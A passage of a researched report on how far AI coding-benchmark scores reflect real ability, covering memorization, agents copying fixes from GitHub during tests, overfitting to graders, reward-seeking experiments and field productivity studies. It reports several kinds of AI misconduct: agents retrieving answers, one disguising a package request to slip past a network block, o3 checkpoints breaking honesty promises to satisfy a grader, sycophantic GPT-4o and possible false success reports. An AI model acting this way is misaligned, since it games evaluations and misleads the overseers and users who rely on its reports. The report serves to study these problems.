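These figures come from the paper's chart, and its text gives somewhat different ones for the last two groups. A model can sometimes guess a file from the issue, which may mention the path. But when the researchers excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still found the file for 70% of the Verified issues and 50% of the newer ones.

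Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remembered individual tasks and also knew SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The chart supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other popular projects. They did do better on Verified than on the newer issues, which is harder to explain without memory of the tasks. However, Verified's issues were screened for clear wording, which may have made the files easier to guess.

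The researchers also gave models the code just before a changed passage and asked them to continue it. The models exactly reproduced at least one passage of the human fix in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the Verified tasks. This is more direct evidence of recall, but the researchers didn't run the test on any other benchmark, so we can't tell how often a model would get a short fix exactly right by guessing.

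In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two Claude models to name every file that a fix had changed. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named them all for 65% of Verified tasks, compared with 12–17% in three other sets of issues. Part of this gap may come from differences in how many files the fixes changed, which the researchers didn't control for. When one correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 succeeded on 73% of Verified tasks, compared with 34–43% in the other sets.

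The advantage shrank further when the model could see a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 84% of Verified issues and 87% of issues in one of the other sets, though it still did 10–15 points worse on the remaining two. An agent working on an issue can also see the files, so these experiments are better at detecting memorization than at measuring how much it adds to a score.

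### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI based its February 2026 decision partly on evidence that models had recalled solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, so its memory of Django's later history had helped it pass a faulty test. Recall therefore helps most on tasks that a skilled newcomer would fail, and it is especially likely to inflate scores on benchmarks whose tests check for details the task doesn't specify.

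OpenAI then automated a test of whether models remembered the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. A separate model judged how much task-specific information each answer added, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three recalled details of some tasks.

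Gemini 3 Flash reproduced Django's fix for usernames that end in a line break, including the new text pattern and the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. The identifier contains the number of the original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the fix from the benchmark or from Django's own records. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from a changed passage in the astronomy library Astropy.

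Such questioning can show that a model has seen a solution, but a model may have seen one and still not reproduce it when questioned. A model might also reproduce a fix after 15 turns of prompting but never during an ordinary attempt at the task. OpenAI published examples without saying what share of the benchmark each model could recall.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that share. Each task description was revealed to a model piece by piece, and experts looked for details in its answers that it had not yet been shown. Each model recalled concrete parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the Verified tasks. The share with any evidence of recall was above 65%, but that includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have inferred from knowing the project.

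### Looking up the fix during a test

OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But agents could find many of the fixes while they worked. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied human fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

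Jain measured the same behavior for the coding-agent company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's 731 runs at maximum effort and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Most of these fixes came from the web, and some from later versions of the code in the project's bundled history. When Jain removed the history and restricted the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

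Lookups affect the score less than their number suggests. Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%) but lost only 14 points without them, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain infers from this that newer models are more resourceful at finding answers, so open access can exaggerate progress from one model to the next.

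Looking up an answer is easier to detect than remembering it from training, because the lookup appears in the record of the run. Testers can also prevent most lookups. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores from cleaned copies of the test images, because the public ones can still contain later versions of the code. Dan and colleagues block every connection except the one to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, and the block stopped the request.

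Searching for an existing fix isn't wrong in itself, since an engineer who discovers that a newer release already fixes a bug should use that fix. But bugs in a company's own code rarely have a published fix, so a score that depends on finding one is weak evidence of how well an agent can fix them.

Agents can still score extremely well without looking up the fixes. With the web blocked and the later history deleted, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out memorization, because the fixes are older than the models.

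### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a fix written after its training data ended, so SWE-rebench collects new GitHub issues and their fixes every month. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks as of June 2026. A task is new only to models trained before it appeared, so SWE-rebench has to keep adding tasks.

Monthly sets are small, and their difficulty varies. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January results (AI-Radar, 2026) and 65.3% of the 57 tasks in February's (AI-Radar, *SWE-rebench*). Since the model was the same, the difference of almost 14 points must come from the tasks, the test setup or chance. A single month's score is too uncertain to show a modest effect of contamination.

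A model's score can also fall on newer tasks for reasons unrelated to memorization. In the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release. The new tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap of almost 30 points.

### Rewriting the old tasks

To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the old tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite` in everything the agent saw. A translator converted the agent's commands back so the original software still ran. For the changes to the code itself, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still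 worked.

| Model | Original tasks | Reworded issues only | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issues made little difference, so paraphrasing a benchmark's questions is not enough to remove the advantage. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 14.4 points lower, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked solutions.

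For GPT-5.4-mini, fully disguising the old tasks removed 11 points of the 30-point gap between its scores on the old and new tasks. The other 19 points are probably due to the new tasks being harder, along with any memorization that still helped on the disguised tasks.

Rewriting a task can make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Real projects seldom call a database query a "ledger", for example. The researchers checked for this by disguising the 110 newer tasks as well, and GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate stayed at 17.3%. That is some evidence that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the model solved only 19 of them. If its pass rate had fallen in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and one test this small can't reliably rule out a drop of that size.

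### Knowing the project and knowing the answer

Even a sound rewriting test can't show whether the lost points came from remembered solutions or from familiarity with the project. In one Django task, the method that Django creates for displaying a field's value was overwriting versions that developers had written. With the original names, the agent searched for the familiar method name, went almost straight to the right file, and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it explored the whole project and needed 217 actions, but it submitted the same patch.

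The agent could benefit from knowing Django without having seen the fix. A company that builds its website with Django would get the same benefit on new bugs, so removing it from the score would understate the agent's value there. A company with private code should expect results closer to the slower run, though its code will usually have more sensible names. SWE-bench suits the first company better because Django supplies 850 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, as Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

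Unfamiliar tasks may also make an agent do much more work even when its pass rate falls only slightly. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only 6 points on the disguised tasks, but it took more than twice as many actions and read 3.5 times as much text.

Some newer models depend less on familiar file names. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) replaced the file paths in 193 older SWE-bench tasks with meaningless labels and let models search and read the code. GPT-4.1-mini's first choice of file was correct in 142 tasks with the real paths and 92 with the labels. GPT-6.1 Sol's first choice was correct in 188 tasks with the real paths and 188 with the labels. But the code inside the files kept its original names, so Sol could still have recognized the project or searched for terms from the issue.

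### High scores on unpublished tasks

The best agents do well even on tasks whose solutions nobody has published, so contamination doesn't explain most of agents' success. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 new changes to existing software and kept the solutions private. Most tasks start from code dated August or September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, although the researchers had chosen the final tasks because leading models found them difficult.

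These scores include partial credit, so they aren't pass rates. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. But results are similar on DeepSWE, an earlier set of original tasks with pass-or-fail grading, where leading models score about 72%. On CORE-Bench, Codex CLI also did about as well on new tasks from other fields as on the main set.

Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their tasks and held back 76, which allows another check for contamination. A future model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones may have trained on the public ones. The comparison will be rough, because each public task accounts for about four percentage points of the public score and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Private tasks also don't stay entirely private, since testing a commercial model normally means sending them to its provider.

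A model can't have memorized a published solution to the new tasks, but it may still know the underlying code well. All but two of the tasks consist only of changes to open-source projects, and earlier versions of those projects may be familiar to the model. The 67.3% result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 can do new work on public software, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a company's private code.

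## Developers' optimization toward benchmarks

A benchmark score can lose much of its meaning even if no test task leaks. Developers know which benchmarks buyers look at and work to do well on them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The regularity behind a benchmark score is that agents that pass more of its tasks also tend to be better at other work. If developers work directly on the score, it can rise without the agents getting better at other work.

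Developers can optimize toward a benchmark in several ways, most of them ordinary engineering. They can write training tasks that resemble the benchmark's, such as bug reports from Python projects with hidden tests. They can adjust the harness until the score goes up, or try many versions and publish the best result. They can also train the model with feedback from an automatic checker, so that it learns to produce whatever the checker accepts.

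All of these except choosing which result to publish can also build real skill. One way to find out how much is to compare two gains:

**Transfer = gain on new work ÷ gain on the benchmark**

If a month of tuning adds 10 points on the benchmark and 8 on comparable new tasks, transfer is 0.8 and most of the gain is skill. If it adds only 1 point on the new tasks, most of the gain came from fitting the test. New tasks with the same kind of checker will expose an agent fitted to particular tasks, but not one that has learned to satisfy that kind of checker. Detecting the second problem also requires a different way of grading, as when METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests.

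### Publishing the best of many versions

Selective reporting can raise a score without improving the agent. Suppose a developer builds ten equally good versions of an agent, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, above the true value. The developer can publish that score without misreporting any result. With a hundred versions, the excess is about 5 points.

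*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that some large developers privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two anonymous chat models, and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores can inflate agents' benchmark results in the same way, and readers of a launch announcement usually can't tell how many versions or settings the developer tried first.

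Rerunning the winning version on the same tasks removes the luck that helped it win, but only new tasks can reveal whether it is fitted to the original ones.

### Coding agents as developers

Outsiders can't watch a company tune its model. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this process, with coding agents doing the developers' job.

In five of the study's tasks, a coding agent received a working agent and tried to raise that agent's score on an existing benchmark, such as a test of web research or of command-line work. The coding agent could rewrite the harness, which consists of the prompts and the code that manages tools and memory, but it couldn't change the underlying model. It saw scores on one set of the benchmark's tasks. The researchers then tested its best-scoring version on other tasks from the same benchmark.

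In ten other tasks, the coding agent built a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a full written requirement and two example cases. Six hidden cases then tested the new agent, including on parts of the requirement that the examples didn't cover.

| Work by the coding agents | Visible cases | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning existing agents, average change | +13.1 points | +1.8 points |
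| Tuning for PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +59.4 points | −15.1 points |
| Tuning for PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8.1 points | −15.2 points |
| New agents that scored at least 90 on the examples (11 of 50 runs) | 90 or more | 9.9 |
| New agents with more time per case, average of ten tasks | 70.3 | 31.5 |

In the tuning tasks, transfer was about 0.14 (1.8 ÷ 13.1). Some of the lost gain was luck, because the procedure picks the version with the highest visible score. But the researchers also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 tuning runs. On PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks, both DeepSeek models wrote instructions for the categories of task they could see and used keywords to choose which to apply. The resulting agents did worse on unseen tasks than the agents they replaced.

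Some tuning did carry over to unseen tasks. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, four of the five coding agents improved the score on those tasks, and the best closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score.

The fall from 90 to 9.9 is the study's most striking result, but it is less informative about benchmarks than the tuning results are. The coding agents had only two examples to work from, while a company tuning for a benchmark may have hundreds of tasks. Many of the new agents were also badly built, which two easy examples didn't reveal. One of the 11 agents had its two examples hard-coded, but across all the new agents, 58% of the hidden-case runs that the researchers traced failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or timed out.

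Wang and colleagues tested coding agents, not human developers, who may be better at noticing when they have fitted a test too closely. But developers now hand much of the work of improving benchmark scores to agents. A company that asks an agent to "improve our score" should withhold some tasks from the agent and use them to judge the result.

### What a checker rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the high-scoring attempts more common. Code and mathematics suit this method because a computer can easily grade attempts by running tests or comparing answers. If the tests are good, the most reliable way to pass them is to write code that works, so much of what the model learns is real skill.

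Training can reward shortcuts when a test can be passed without solving the task. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 20% of the time, while code written only for the inputs in the test passes 60% of the time. Training will then reward the shortcut three times as often. On an easy task, where an honest attempt passes 95% of the time, the shortcut has no advantage. The incentive to take shortcuts should therefore be strongest on tasks near the limit of what the model can do, which are the tasks developers most need for training. The agents that wrote the key-value store faced a similar incentive, although in that case the loop revised a program rather than the model.

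In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could pass major agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

A checker also can't distinguish careful work from luck. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It compared each passing run with references built from other runs that had passed the same task, and labeled a pass "lucky" if the agent had reached it by disorderly trial and error. The rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%, depending on the model. Ranking the models by the quality of their work instead of by pass rate moved some of them by as many as five places. A lucky pass can still produce a good patch, but training that rewards only the pass will reinforce disorderly runs along with careful ones.

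### Learning what the grader wants

Besides individual shortcuts, training might also teach a model the more general strategy of inferring what the grader rewards and doing it. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like one that follows the user's wishes as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping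 an explicit promise of honesty and finishing a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a statement in the prompt can look like a test. When they stated the beliefs directly to the newer GPT-5.5, the model recognized the setup in one example and wrote the code the user would prefer.

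Later versions also sided more with the grader on small matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left the grader out, behavior changed comparatively little during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents described.

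The experiment tested unfinished versions of o3 without the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release, so it doesn't show how the released product behaved. o3 is also now an old model. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, but they measured it over only one developer's training run.

If the tendency survives in a released model, a benchmark is poorly suited to reveal it, because a benchmark has a grader and a model that aims to satisfy graders should do well there. In deployment there may be no grader, or only a weak one, such as a user who glances at a summary. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing then ties the model's behavior to what its developers intended. The model could, for example, falsely report success, since such a user may check only that the report looks right.

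### Checkable work and work that needs judgment

If developers get much of their progress from automatic checkers, agents should be improving fastest at work that a computer can check. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. That rate is about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months. The time horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

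METR also gave models work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A year ago the models' work was "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5's is now "borderline above the bar". But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The bar may therefore be lower than the standard for real use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

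These results show that agents are weaker at judgment, but they don't establish that judgment is improving more slowly. Going from clearly below a standard to borderline above it in a year is a large step, and METR has no time horizon for judgment work to compare with the other one. Faisal notes that there are few judgment tasks, which makes their rate of improvement hard to predict. Judgment may well also be harder to improve. A model can get a verdict on code in seconds, but a researcher may need months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so there are far fewer verdicts to train on.

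### How solid the fast trend is

Most of the time horizon's weaknesses affect its level more than its growth rate. METR compares models with the time people need for each task, which it has often had to estimate. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

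The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent pace, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes by March 2025.

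The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, objects that METR tests models on a kind of work that developers are trying to make them better at. Better statistics can't answer this objection, because it concerns what the trend represents. METR acknowledged in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year after the January update. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, but the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

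Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some evidence that developers' choice of targets affects how fast capabilities improve. It compared trends in four measures of capability, three of which sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024: Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Progress on these three was roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. The three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. Epoch therefore cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

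The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. A computer can score the code automatically, so easy checking alone doesn't guarantee fast progress. Epoch suggests that WeirdML didn't accelerate because recent training hasn't focused on this kind of setup. The evidence is limited, though, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Epoch's finding that the other three measures accelerated also isn't independent of METR's finding, because METR's horizon is one of the three.

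The split between checkable and judgment-based tasks doesn't fully explain agents' uneven results in real research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's report on how its agents handle research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Both are technical work, and the agents did worse on the one that looks more like a coding benchmark. Even a task made up entirely of code can differ from the code that agents have practiced on.

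OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's tasks were both easier to do and easier to check, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while agents carry out well-defined tasks. That division fits the idea that agents are weaker at judgment, although a company might also keep those decisions with people to stay in control.

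### Useful targets and feedback from users

Working toward a benchmark is often a good way to improve an agent. Companies need bugs fixed, and training an agent for a bug-fixing test usually produces one that fixes more bugs. Leading agents don't do badly on new, unpublished coding tasks, as they would if they had only become better at satisfying familiar tests.

AgentSWE also contains evidence that a visible target helps. When Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent no examples, the PDF translators it built scored zero on the hidden cases in all three attempts. With two examples, the translators averaged 34.3, and the score for presentations rose from 4.2 to 33.5. Four examples didn't improve the PDF score further, and the score for presentations fell to 15.2, though with three attempts per condition, that fall could be partly chance. The first two examples made the requirement concrete,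 but two more didn't get the agents to cover the rest of it.

Developers can also train on feedback from their users, which reduces their dependence on benchmarks. This feedback comes from people who need the work done, and it is based on real requests and code. Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

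But developers can also optimize acceptance too far. An autocomplete model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only what is obvious, when the programmer might have gained more from help with a difficult line. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, because the new version flattered users excessively, although users had seemed to like it in trials before the release. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

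Users also judge only what they can see, usually soon after the agent finishes. The experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so ratings will tend not to reflect them. A convincing false report may even get a better rating than an honest admission of failure.

A benchmark's checker can detect some failures more reliably than customer ratings. When an airline agent gives in to a persistent customer and grants a refund that the policy forbids, τ-bench marks the task as failed because the final database state is wrong. The customer would probably rate the agent highly for granting the refund.

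## How large the difference is in field studies

No study seems to have measured the whole difference between laboratory and production performance for any one agent. The widely repeated claim that agents do 37% worse in production comes from a mistaken citation. Field studies have examined other questions, such as whether developers finish sooner with AI, how much freedom companies give their agents, and whether a better model gets more code merged. Some found substantial gains.

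### The 37% claim

Commentators trace the 37% figure to *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which proposes a framework called CLEAR for judging business agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks but ran none in production. The paper takes the number from "Liu et al. 2024", which it cites as documenting a gap between lab and production.

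The cited paper is *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), an AWS report with no author named Liu. Shu and colleagues tested whether a supervising agent with several specialists does better than a single agent with all the tools. They wrote 30 scenarios for each of three fields. One language model simulated the user, another simulated the tools' replies, and a third judged whether the agents had met every requirement, such as booking the right flight. All the agents in this comparison ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

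| Scenarios | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 |

The only 37% in the paper is in the last row, and it doesn't measure deployment. It is the advantage of a team over a single agent on 30 simulated software tasks, of which the team passed 27 and the single agent passed 16.

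Mehta also reports that CLEAR predicts "production success" better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.41. "Production success" here means ratings by 15 leaders of AI deployments, who judged from test results whether the agents were ready to deploy. The ratings suggest that buyers care about more than accuracy, but the ratings are only forecasts of success. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives one agent a success rate of 70.3% on single runs and 72.8% on eight runs in a row, and calls this a drop of 10.8%.

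### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, as restated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

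*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentator's blog post, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. People's own estimates of time saved are therefore weak evidence, even when they know the work well. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, which are long out of date.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

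| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

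Withholding a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is only 4%. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, but in this example two of the ten tasks account for 36 of the 37.6 hours saved.

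Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else also had trouble recording how long each task took.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed developers up, but Becker and colleagues call their data "only very weak evidence" for how much. They therefore warn against citing the 18% figure as a finding.

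Time saved can also overstate the value of AI. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked about speed and value separately, because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent takes one hour to write ten small utilities that would have taken a developer ten hours, the calculated saving is nine hours, even if nobody needed the utilities and the team gained nothing from them.

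### How companies restrict their agents

Companies rarely give deployed agents as much freedom as agents have on benchmarks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a deployed system. Among the deployed agents, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5. By contrast, the agent that worked on the Django display bug described earlier took dozens of actions on its own.

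Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out their agent's sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

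Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that investigates system faults for one company can read the production systems but not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. Other agents have only the permissions of the employee they are helping. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own staff, where mistakes do less harm and an expert is nearby.

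These restrictions change which failures appear in the field. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, so a clean record is little evidence of what it would do with write access. If an engineer discards an agent's wrong reports, the mistakes waste the engineer's time but may never be recorded as incidents. The agents that deleted Jason Lemkin's data and bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler had much more freedom.

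Few of the teams could have compared field results with benchmark results, because 15 of the 20 had no benchmark for their agent. Those 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. In the survey, 74% reported that people checked the agent's output, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Some feedback also arrives late. The insurance team may learn of an error only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

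Better models didn't always help these teams. Some found that a new model broke prompts and tests built around the old one, so they kept the old model running alongside it. Still, of the builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Several interviewees said that even agents that take minutes to respond are about ten times as fast as people.

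Pan and colleagues caution against treating these percentages as fixed rates for the industry. They recruited partly through their own professional networks and looked for working systems, so they probably missed many failed projects. Their data also end in November 2025, and companies may have loosened the limits since then as models improved.

### Better models and merged work

A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. Merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged work, while adopting a coding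 agent at all raised it far more.

The forced switch avoids one problem with studying ordinary upgrades, which is that developers who adopt a new model early may differ from those who wait. In June, nobody chose when to lose Fable 5. Still, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and developers may have spent that time finishing work already under way. The number of merged changes can also stay flat because reviewers have no time to review more, even if each change takes the developer less effort.

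METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

The pilot and Hua's study don't contradict each other. METR's comparison used an older model than Opus 4.8 and a task whose numerical score kept improving as people worked. Once someone merges a software change, a faster or better version of it usually adds nothing to the total.

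Merge data also don't cover what happens after the merge. A team may revert a change a week later or spend months repairing it, and there seem to be no good public figures for how often either happened to agent-written code in 2026. The merged performance changes described earlier show that some errors introduced by AI escape human review, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often this happens. They propose that companies track it by checking past work for defects that reviewers missed.

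### Faster research at Anthropic

Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps in real work comes from Anthropic, a company that builds it. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that it was.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It compared the recent rate of progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

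| Estimate | Recent rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

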